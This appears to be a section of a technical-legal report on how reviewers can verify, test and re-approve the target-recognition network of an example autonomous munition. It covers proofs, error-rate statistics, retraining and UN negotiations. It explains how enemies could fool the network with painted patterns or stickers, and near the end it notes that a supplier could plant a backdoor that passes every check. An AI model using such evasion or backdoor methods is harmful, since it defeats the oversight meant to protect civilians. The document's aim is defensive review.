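The most encouraging evidence comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt aircraft software with formal methods, including a verified operating-system kernel that keeps components apart. DARPA describes testing with simulated cyber-attacks, first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. At the start, the attackers easily hijacked the quadcopter's original software, but eighteen months later they could not hijack the new version.

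Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, one of the contractors, said that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). No proof can support a claim that broad. An attacker who sends false satellite-navigation signals needs no software fault, because the autopilot receives what looks like ordinary data. HACMS shows that proofs can hold up against skilled attacks on the part they cover.

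In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate work among several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the rest of the machine, and in supporting tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, according to a passage that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list.

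For a reviewer, that finding means that the proofs worked and that testers should concentrate on the edges of what was proved. Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* add that a specification can promise too much or too little, and recommend testing specifications and feeding unexpected data to the interfaces. In the example munition, the edges include the code that passes the network's scores to the decision layer, the radio driver, and the specification of "near the edge". A developer who has proved the network's properties can sensibly cut testing only in the part covered by the proof, but will be tempted to cut it across the whole weapon.

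### An enemy who looks for the false assumption

Unlike wind, an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that cause a weapon to fail, even if those conditions rarely occur by chance. Suppose the recognition network mistakes a bus for a tank only when the sun strikes a certain pattern of panels, which happens by chance on one mission in 10,000. An enemy who captures a munition and finds the pattern can paint it on every bus in a town.

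Deliberate violations of the proof's assumptions tend to cluster. If chance alone caused the errors, the probability of three wrong attacks in 50 missions would be about one in 50 million. After the third, a commander should conclude that somebody has found a weakness and ground the fleet. Commanders need records from each flight to detect such a cluster, but a munition that explodes on its target destroys its records. It therefore has to transmit its pictures and scores before impact, and headquarters should treat missing records as a possible sign of jamming.

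Before fielding the weapon, the developer can pay a team to try to make one of the proof's assumptions false without the munition detecting it. The team would get the proof files and might use a false signal, a sticker larger than the certificate allows, or an altered network file. Ordinary test teams try to make the aircraft crash or miss instead. A reviewer should ask who was on the team and which assumptions it managed to violate.

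### Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. They accept that the model will be imperfect, but argue that its assumptions are at least written down, so others can inspect, criticise and improve them.

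Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argues that proofs concern symbols, so strong guarantees about the physical world also require an accurate model and good enough measurements of the starting conditions. He doubts that either is possible for the complicated situations that matter most. He also argues that a document alone can't provide such a guarantee, because a buyer has to keep inspecting the physical thing to know that the proof still applies.

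Dalrymple and colleagues have the better case on the munition's search area. The proof assumes limits on speed, wind, position error and the time between checks. Engineers can measure all four, and the munition can monitor them in flight and switch to a fallback if one exceeds its limit. Dickson's demand for inspection still applies, but power-up tests and a fingerprint of the network file meet much of it.

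For target recognition, Dickson is closer to the truth. The proof's main assumption is that the camera will record only pictures like those the proof covers, and nothing on board can reliably measure whether that holds. Advocates can answer that testing relies on the same assumption without stating it. That is a good reason to prefer a written assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Assigning a probability to its failure, as engineers do for storms or worn parts, is also less useful in war because the enemy influences how often it fails.

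A written list of assumptions would also help an enemy, because it would show ways to defeat the weapon. Keeping the list secret is sensible, but a reviewer should suppose that the enemy will work it out from captured munitions. Approval should not depend on any assumption that an enemy could make false without the munition detecting the change. The reviewer can instead limit the munition to places where its failure would not put civilians at risk.

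## Measuring error rates that cannot be proved

A reviewer still needs to know how often the recognition network will mistake a bus for a tank. The developer has to estimate this rate from trials, because the proofs cover only flight, timing, firing rules and small changes to particular pictures.

A trial supports a weaker claim than a proof, but one that covers a wider range of conditions. The claim is that failures probably occur less often than some limit in conditions like those of the trial. "Probably" has an exact meaning here, and a reviewer can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

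### Trials without a failure

Suppose the network mistakes a vehicle it should leave alone for a target with probability p, and each trial shows it one such vehicle. The chance of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer has seen no mistakes, the usual convention is to rule out any p that would give such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

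(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If the network makes one error during the test, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 trials, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

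"95 per cent confidence" means that a network with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that 95 per cent of the networks that pass are good enough. If a developer trains 20 networks that all just miss the standard and tests each on fresh pictures, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck. The reviewer should ask how many versions the developer tested and whether the one in the file has passed a new test since the developer chose it.

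### False alarms on a mission

Suppose the example munition's network detects 99 per cent of lawful targets and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of other vehicles. With 99 other vehicles for each lawful target, half of all alarms are then wrong, as before. The chance of at least one false alarm on a mission is

1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63 per cent

Some of those false alarms would come after the munition had struck the right target. If it attacks the first vehicle it flags and meets the vehicles in random order, it strikes a wrong one on about 37 per cent of missions. The table shows how these figures change with the false-alarm rate if detection stays at 99 per cent.

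| False alarms per vehicle | Missions with a false alarm | Alarms that are right | Missions that strike a wrong vehicle | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 50% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.4% | 91% | 4.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.05% | 299,572 |

Even at the error rate in the last row, the munitions would pass 99,000 vehicles they should leave alone in a campaign of 1,000 missions, and the chance of at least one false alarm would again be 63 per cent.

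### What counts as a trial

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the developer drew them from the conditions of use. Test programmes can easily violate both assumptions. If a developer parks 30 civilian vehicles on a range and flies past each one 100 times without a false alarm, the test has 3,000 passes. But a network that classifies a particular lorry correctly once will probably do so every time, so the test may contain little more information than 30 independent trials, which would rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent.

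Errors can also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose the 1 per cent false-alarm rate comes entirely from missions at dusk, which make up 4 per cent of all missions, and the network flags a quarter of the vehicles it should ignore then. A dusk mission would produce about 25 false alarms, and the other missions none. The 63 per cent figure would be wrong, and the reviewer could prevent the false alarms by forbidding use at dusk. An overall rate does not show this, so a developer should report rates separately for each hour, season and type of vehicle.

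Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a program's reliability depends on its environment. They saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, an account of the legal and engineering issues in weapons reviews, cite a 2008 American advisory report on target recognition systems that worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable in the field. The report attributed this to "unrealistic controlled data for assessing the performance of algorithms".

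Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers to know how forces will use a weapon, and to turn that knowledge into operational guidelines that account for its technical problems. They add that secrecy often makes this difficult, because programmes split up the details of a weapon's capability and classify them. A false-alarm rate is nearly useless to a reviewer without the test conditions, so access to those conditions is worth insisting on.

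### How far testing can go

Some reliability requirements are far too strict to check by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and they would need several for a good estimate.

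Repairing faults as they are found doesn't avoid the problem. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli analyzed, removing six bugs cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

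A recognition network is easier to test than flight-control software, because each vehicle is a separate trial. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could run 300,000 stored pictures in a little over eight hours. Collecting 300,000 independent pictures from realistic conditions and labelling them correctly is harder. If people mislabel one picture in 1,000, the test set contains about 300 wrong labels, but a network with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would make only about three mistakes. A simulator can label its pictures correctly and automatically, but the test then measures the error rate on simulated pictures.

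Testing whole munitions in flight is more limited. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no other knowledge should conclude from a period t₀ without failure. The chance of surviving a further period t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 100 failure-free hours of flight, the chance of another 100 without failure is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 900 is 10 per cent. Anyone who claims a higher chance must rely on earlier beliefs about the weapon, such as confidence in its designers. A developer's good record gives only limited support. If all ten of its earlier products met their requirements, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, and only if it resembles the others.

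In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can pay for. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often quoted them as doing so. They also noted that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers were correct.

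### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the chance of an error on the next case by ranking its score among those of earlier cases. Suppose the developer photographs 99 buses, records the network's score for "tracked armoured vehicle" on each, and sets the firing threshold at the highest score. If nothing distinguishes the next bus the munition encounters from those 99, each of the 100 buses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new bus scores above the threshold is at most 1 in 100. With n photographed buses, the chance is at most 1 in n + 1.

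The argument requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it does require exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 buses is equally likely. Independent pictures taken under the same conditions are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the developer photographed the 99 buses in summer and the new one is covered in snow, if the 99 pictures are successive frames of one bus, or if an enemy has painted the new bus to look like a tank.

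The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 99 buses the developer might have photographed. An unlucky set gives a low threshold, which more buses will exceed. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of future buses exceed the threshold, the developer needs 299 buses, the same number as in the first row of the table of false-alarm rates.

### "Proved with high probability"

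Some verification tools apply this kind of reasoning to a network's outputs. Typically, the program draws random pictures from a norm ball, runs the network on each, and calculates bounds on the scores. It can then guarantee, with a stated confidence, that at least a given share of random pictures from the ball (for example, 99.9 per cent) score within those bounds. Exchangeability is easy to satisfy because the program draws every picture itself.

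But an enemy doesn't choose pictures at random. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture may change by up to two steps of brightness, and the network gives the wrong answer whenever the average change exceeds half a step. Random changes mostly cancel, and their average typically differs from zero by less than 0.03 steps, so even a million random pictures would almost certainly contain no failure. An enemy can make the network fail by raising every number by two steps. A guarantee that random changes almost never cause failure would still be true, but a sound and complete verifier given enough time would find a counterexample.

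At least two tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and its successor n2v, can produce probabilistic guarantees as well as ordinary proofs. NNV's developers say the probabilistic mode scales better to large networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. The scoring rules have no separate category for a probabilistic answer, so a developer could truthfully say that a tool from the competition had reported the recognition network safe, and a lawyer could easily mistake this for a proof.

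The reviewer should ask which mode produced each result. If the mode was probabilistic, the file should state the confidence, the share of inputs the result covers and how the program sampled the inputs. Certificates from randomized smoothing also have a stated confidence, but each covers every picture within its radius.

### Failure rates in weapons law and policy

Weapons law already sets numerical limits on failure rates. Amended Protocol II (1996), which belongs to the same UN convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, restricts landmines. Its Technical Annex requires that no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

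If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that fails 1 per cent of the time is enough, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is one in 1,000. A shared fault, such as damage on landing, would invalidate that calculation. The annex gives no confidence level or test method. At 95 per cent confidence, a state would need to test 29 mines without a failure to support the 30-day figure and 2,995 to support the 120-day one.

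American policy on cluster munitions shows how a limit on error rates can be relaxed or waived. These weapons scatter small bomblets, and those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill civilians years later. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces could use only types that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In November 2017 his successor's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using older stocks until enough replacements arrived. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or include features that made duds less dangerous. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells whose dud rate it put at up to 2.35 per cent, after President Biden waived a 1 per cent limit that Congress had set for exports.

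Test figures have also proved too optimistic. The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, had a claimed failure rate of about 1 per cent. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and other investigators put the rate there at about 10 per cent. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), which the United States has not joined, exempts weapons that have a list of design features, such as fewer than ten bomblets, and doesn't use a failure rate.

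These limits all concern weapons that stay dangerous after an attack, and none sets an allowed rate of attacks on the wrong object. They are a good precedent for a numerical limit on how often the example munition's warhead fails to disarm, but a much weaker one for a limit on how often the munition mistakes a bus for a tank.

### Whether a rate is better evidence than a proof

For target recognition, a measured error rate is better evidence than a robustness certificate. It shows how often the system makes the error that kills civilians, and the test images can come from the weapon's own camera under the conditions the lawyer has to approve. A robustness certificate covers only slight variations of existing photographs.

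There are two serious objections to relying on error rates. A rate is an average, and an enemy can make rare cases common. The law also judges each attack separately, so a low average doesn't excuse striking a bus that the commander could have identified. The available robustness certificates don't overcome either objection, because they usually don't cover real stickers meant to fool the network, and a certified label can still be wrong.

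For the search area, a proof is better than measurement. The number of vehicles in the area doesn't affect a proof, and an enemy can defeat one only by breaking a stated assumption, such as the limit on position error. But a proof can be mistaken, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

Developers can sometimes combine proof with testing. Suppose a proof covers 90 per cent of the situations a component will meet, and the requirement is no more than one failure in 1,000 overall. The component may then fail in up to one in 100 of the remaining situations, and the developer can support that with 299 error-free trials there instead of 2,995 across all situations. The developer also has to show that the uncovered share is no more than 10 per cent. This could save a lot of testing for a steering network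 but almost none for the recognition network, because a new picture will hardly ever fall inside a norm ball around an old one.

### What rate would be enough

No rule of targeting law gives a number. A reviewer who reads "reasonable certainty" as 95 per cent can still work out what a measured rate permits. If the munition detects 99 per cent of lawful targets, meets one of them and N other vehicles, and mistakes each of those with probability p, the share of its alarms that are right is

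0.99/(0.99 + N × p)

With p at 1 in 1,000, this stays above 95 per cent if N is 52 or less. The reviewer could therefore approve the munition only for areas with about 50 other vehicles or fewer, instead of rejecting it because it fails with 99. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow about 520. This limit is more useful than a single pass mark because the commander can check it before launch, but it still assumes that one lawful target is there.

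Five false alarms in 100 may still be too many, depending on what the other vehicles are. Attacking an enemy supply lorry by mistake mostly wastes a munition. A commander would need far more certainty if the other vehicles were buses full of refugees, and a single error rate for all vehicles would not provide it.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon, recommends that reliability requirements be attainable, testable and relevant to operations. A reviewer who demands an error rate of 1 in 100,000 when the developer has only 5,000 independent pictures is asking for evidence the developer cannot produce. If all 5,000 trials are error-free, the strongest claim they support at 95 per cent confidence is an error rate of no more than about 1 in 1,700, and the conditions of use should reflect that limit.

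Developers may not volunteer measured error rates. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A reviewer should ask for a measured rate even when the standard does not mention one.

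### Comparing the munition with people

Soldiers also attack the wrong vehicles, so a munition that does so less often might save lives. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce total risk because the human work it replaces fails so often. It would be strange to reject a weapon for an error rate that an army accepts from its own pilots.

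It is hard to compare the munition's error rate fairly with a human's, because few armies could give a human error rate for the same vehicles, distances and light. Without one, the claim that the munition does better is a guess. People's mistakes differ from one person to the next, but every munition of a given version has the same network, so if an enemy finds a pattern that fools one, it will probably fool them all.

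The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons: The Enduring Relevance of Humans*, argues that critics are wrong to look only at how reliable the systems themselves are. A commander who launches the munition only where reconnaissance has found no civilian traffic makes the munition's false alarms much less dangerous without changing the network. That is a good reason to test the munition together with the procedures for its use, but the test result no longer applies if a tired or hurried commander skips the reconnaissance.

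The human in the comparison should also be the best one available for that attack. A soldier with two seconds to look at a vehicle is easy to outperform. Sari notes that an autonomous weapon has far less processing capacity than a deployed headquarters can use. If the commander could have had an analyst watch the vehicle from a drone for ten minutes, the weapon must be compared with that analyst. An attacker who must do everything feasible to verify a target can't justify a worse method by showing that it outperforms an average soldier.

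## Repeating the proof and the legal review after the network changes

Suppose the developer retrains the example munition's recognition network every two weeks on pictures from recent missions. An update may fix a fault, such as mistaking a bus for a tank in low sun, but it also produces a new network, and the proofs and error rates in the reviewer's file describe the old one.

### What ends a proof

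A tiny change to a network's weights can make a proven property false. The toy steering network adds the outputs of two units, and with its original weights the sum never exceeds 1. If retraining changes the first unit's weight from 1 to 1.001, the output at x = 1 becomes 1.001, which violates the property. The theorem is still true of the old weights, but the munition no longer uses them.

A reviewer can tie a proof to one network by recording a cryptographic hash of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. A matching hash is necessary for the proof to still apply, but it is not sufficient, because some changes void a proof without altering the file.

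| Change | Why the old proof no longer applies | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Every weight is new | The specification |
| Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) | Some weights have moved | The specification and often much of the proof search |
| Compression (rounding weights or deleting small ones) | The scores differ slightly | The same as for fine-tuning |
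| New chip or compiler | The same weights may give differently rounded scores | The proof in exact arithmetic, with a new limit on rounding |
| New target type | The property is different | Proofs about flight and timing |
| Learning in the field | Each munition may end up with its own weights | Only proofs that don't depend on those weights |

The proofs about the search area, the time limit and the abort still hold after the recognition network is replaced, because they concern the monitor and the firing program. The robustness certificates and the measured false-alarm rate no longer apply.

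### Carrying a margin over

The developer can sometimes reuse a proof that left room to spare. Suppose a verifier has proved that the old network scores "tank" at least 0.8 above "truck" for every picture in some region. The developer then proves that each of the new network's scores is within 0.3 of the old one throughout that region. At worst, "tank" falls by 0.3 and "truck" rises by 0.3, so

new margin ≥ 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2

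The new network therefore still prefers "tank" everywhere in the region. If the scores can differ by 0.5, the same sum gives −0.2. The new network may still prefer "tank" throughout the region, since both scores might move in the same direction, but the old proof no longer guarantees it. The developer has to run the verifier on the new network.

That property guards against missing a tank. For a bus, the reviewer cares whether the "tank" score stays below the firing threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the old network never gives a set of bus pictures a "tank" score above 0.5. If the new network's scores differ from the old ones by at most 0.3, they stay at or below 0.8. A difference of up to 0.5 would allow a score of 1.0.

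The developer has to prove the 0.3 limit for the whole region, because a comparison on sample pictures could miss the one where the networks differ most. Calculating each network's range separately and then subtracting gives a loose limit. If the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, for x from 0 to 1, the separate ranges allow a difference of 2.1. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. In 2020 Brandon Paulsen and colleagues built ReluDiff, a verifier that uses this second approach by tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer.

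Small changes add up over successive updates. If each update can move every score by 0.05, the guaranteed margin shrinks by 0.1 every two weeks, and the eighth update uses up the entire 0.8 margin. The developer then needs a new proof, even if no single update changed much.

### Starting from the old search

A verifier that uses branch and bound spends much of its time finding which splits help. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores the old network's splits as a tree and reuses them on the updated network.

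For the earlier toy network, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), the verifier first failed to prove that y never exceeds 0.6, then split on the first unit and succeeded on both branches. If retraining changes the first term to 1.05·ReLU(x), IVAN can start from those two branches, where the upper bounds are 0 and 0.525, and skip the failed attempt. It can also drop old splits that barely tightened the bounds.

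IVAN calculates every bound with the new weights, so the result is a complete proof about the new network. The old proof only guides the search, so a mistake in it would waste time but could not produce a false certificate. The margin argument, however, depends on the old proof being correct.

The savings are useful but modest. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on small image networks and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. FANC, an earlier tool by Ugare and colleagues, was up to 4.1 times as fast on compressed networks. FANC proves that the later layers give the right answer for every intermediate value in a region, then only has to show that the earlier layers map each set of pictures into that region. For randomized smoothing, the group reported certifying a compressed network up to three times as fast.

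At 2.4 times the speed, a two-week verification run would take about six days, which could matter to a developer on a two-week cycle. But where the work doubles with every split, that speedup allows only one or two more splits. The speedup will rarely settle a case that the old run left unresolved, because there is no finished proof to start from.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the old tree to find the branches most likely to contain a counterexample and check those first. Their tool, Olive, clearly outperforms IVAN when the new network breaks the property and roughly matches it when the property holds. This suits a developer who mainly wants to know quickly whether an update has broken something. The limits of proof reuse are still an open question, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent paper on the subject.

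### Proving a range of networks at once

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace each weight with a range before the network is updated and prove the property for every network whose weights lie within those ranges. If the weights stay within the ranges after retraining, the developer can reuse the result without running the verifier again.

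Suppose the control surfaces in the toy steering example can deliver 1.1 and both of the network's weights may lie anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05. The output is then at most 1.05, so one proof covers every such network. Retrained weights of 0.98 and 1.03 need no new proof, but a weight of 1.2 does.

Wider weight ranges allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, and the method can use only ranges for which the proof still succeeds. In a large network, those ranges will be narrow. If a unit takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight can rise or fall by 0.001, its output can rise or fall by 1, which is more than the 0.8 margin.

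Wei and Liu also treat the case in which only the last layer changes. The verifier can then reuse its bounds for all the earlier layers and recompute only the last. A developer could therefore freeze most of the recognition network and retrain only its last layer every two weeks. Each check would take much less computation, but the frozen layers could not learn to detect new features, so some faults could not be fixed until a larger update.

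### When the rules require another review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not specify how much change makes an old weapon new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after they have passed a review. In a 2023 article, Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue that reviews of autonomous weapons should start early in development and continue throughout the weapon's life. Continuing review suits a network that changes every two weeks much better than a single review before fielding, but it creates far more work for the few lawyers who do it.

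Directive 3000.09 requires new tests more often than new senior approvals. After initial operational testing, developers have to verify and test any change to the weapon to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one possible cause of such changes. A modified weapon needs new approval from the senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Ordinary updates to the example munition would therefore always need tests but might rarely need the officials' approval. The military departments also have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews of modified weapons.

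The Department also requires regression tests, which repeat earlier checks on the new software and look for new operating states or new transitions between them. These tests work well for the decision layer. But a retrained recognition network leaves the munition with the same four phases and transitions, so the search for new ones could find nothing even if the munition had started attacking different vehicles.

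### "Significant", "substantial" or "material"

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS would have had states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By 2 September 2026, "substantial" had replaced "significant". In the United Nations (2026) transcript for that day, Mexico shares other delegations' concerns about the new term, Mozambique finds "material" clearer, and the British delegate argues that materiality is the more familiar standard in legal reviews. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair adopted "material" throughout his next draft because "substantially" carried an "unhelpful ambiguity".

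None of these words was defined in measurable terms. In ordinary legal usage, a material fact is one that could affect a decision, while "substantial" suggests a large change. Retraining may shift millions of weights without moving any vehicle's score across the firing threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 changes only one number but might expose many more buses to attack.

The delegations disagreed about more than the word. In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the American delegate says he cannot accept the clause on modified weapons. Russia asks the chair to delete one sub-paragraph as redundant, but its letter is missing from the machine transcript. Britain objects that the clause would test whether the modification complies with the law, when the real issue is whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully. The same objection applies to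 the margin argument, because a proof that the new network differs little from the old one is reassuring only if the old one was good enough.

Brazil recalled an earlier American proposal and suggested referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use a weapon. This version would probably be the easiest to apply to the example munition. The limit of about 52 other vehicles in the area was based on a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If an update doubles the rate to 1 in 500, the limit drops to about 26. The reviewer then has to correct the conditions in the approval.

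On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate was still referring to a paragraph on legal reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, her country understood it to mean that each state conducts the reviews according to its own obligations. She did not mention the clause on modified weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list it among the deletions. Neither source shows whether the clause survived, so a reviewer should take the wording from the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. That wording may change again, since AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states have until 2028 to work out a possible accord.

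### Weapons that change their own settings

The chair's September draft also added the word "material" to the clause against weapons that modify their own mission parameters without human intervention. In the same statement of 4 September, Türkiye understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

The example munition's clearest mission parameters are its search area, duration and target type. A program that extended its own search time would plainly fall under the clause. It is less clear whether the clause covers learning in flight. The specified target type would still be "tracked armoured vehicle", but the network could start applying that label to tractors. A reviewer should treat this as a change of target type, because the label matters only for which vehicles the munition selects. The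 developer can avoid the question by storing the weights in memory that the munition cannot write to after launch.

The clause would not stop the two-week updates, because engineers make them. It may also require little of the human involved. If a soldier presses "accept" on an untested update, a human has intervened without knowing what changed.

### Three policies for two-week updates

The strictest policy is a full legal review of every update, or 26 a year. Even if each took only ten days, the target that Hegseth set for counter-drone weapons, reviews would occupy 260 days of the year. By the tenth update, reviewers would probably be copying earlier reviews. The evidence would also be hard to produce, because supporting a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for each version would require nearly 3,000 new, independent, correctly labelled pictures every two weeks, or about 78,000 a year. Until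 each review finished, munitions in the field would keep the old network and its known faults.

A less demanding policy is to rerun every old proof on the new network and call in the reviewer only if one fails. This catches some faults, but it needs a rule for which failures should trigger a review. An update might lose ten robustness certificates and gain thirty, and losing a guarantee that the network separates lorries from vans matters much less than losing a guarantee that it scores a bus below the firing threshold.

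The more serious weakness is that a changed network can pass every old proof and still behave differently on inputs the proofs don't cover. Suppose the developer adds 5,000 pictures of tanks hidden under branches to the training data, and the new network learns that branches on a roof suggest a tank. None of the old proofs involves a vehicle with branches on it, so they all still hold. But the network now scores a farmer's lorry loaded with brushwood above the threshold, and because no proof failed, nobody asks for a new legal review.

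Running both networks on recent flight footage is a good way to look for such changes. People need to examine only the vehicles on which the networks disagree, so nobody has to label the footage in advance. If the old network is wrong about fewer than 1 in 1,000 vehicles and the two disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000, the new one is wrong about fewer than 2 in 1,000. If each of the first two claims has 95 per cent confidence, the conclusion has at least 90 per cent. But the comparison can find the brushwood problem only if the footage includes a loaded lorry.

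Under the remaining policy, the reviewer approves a bounded range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that use machine learning, through what it calls predetermined change control plans. For the example munition, the reviewer might accept an update without a new review if:

- the target type and the approved conditions of use stay the same
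- the false-alarm rate on new pictures stays within the approved limit for each type of civilian vehicle
- every proof that keeps a bus below the firing threshold still holds
- the new network disagrees with the last fully reviewed version on no more than 1 in 1,000 vehicles
- fewer than six months have passed since the last full review

Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version, rather than the version just before it, stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. The developer would still have to repeat the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires after every change.

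This policy looks the best of the three for the example munition, but it covers only the kinds of change that the reviewer thought to limit. The brushwood lorry problem could still go undetected. So could a backdoor, because a dishonest supplier who knew the limits could train a network to meet all of them and still respond to a secret pattern. The limits also apply only to the network, so checking them would not show that the enemy had started moving refugees in captured armoured vehicles.

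Under any of these policies, munitions in different depots will soon carry different versions. A commander might then plan an attack around a limit of 52 other vehicles and launch a munition whose network supports a limit of only 26. The munition should therefore report the hash of its network when it powers up, and the launch software should refuse any version that is not currently approved for the planned area and time of day.
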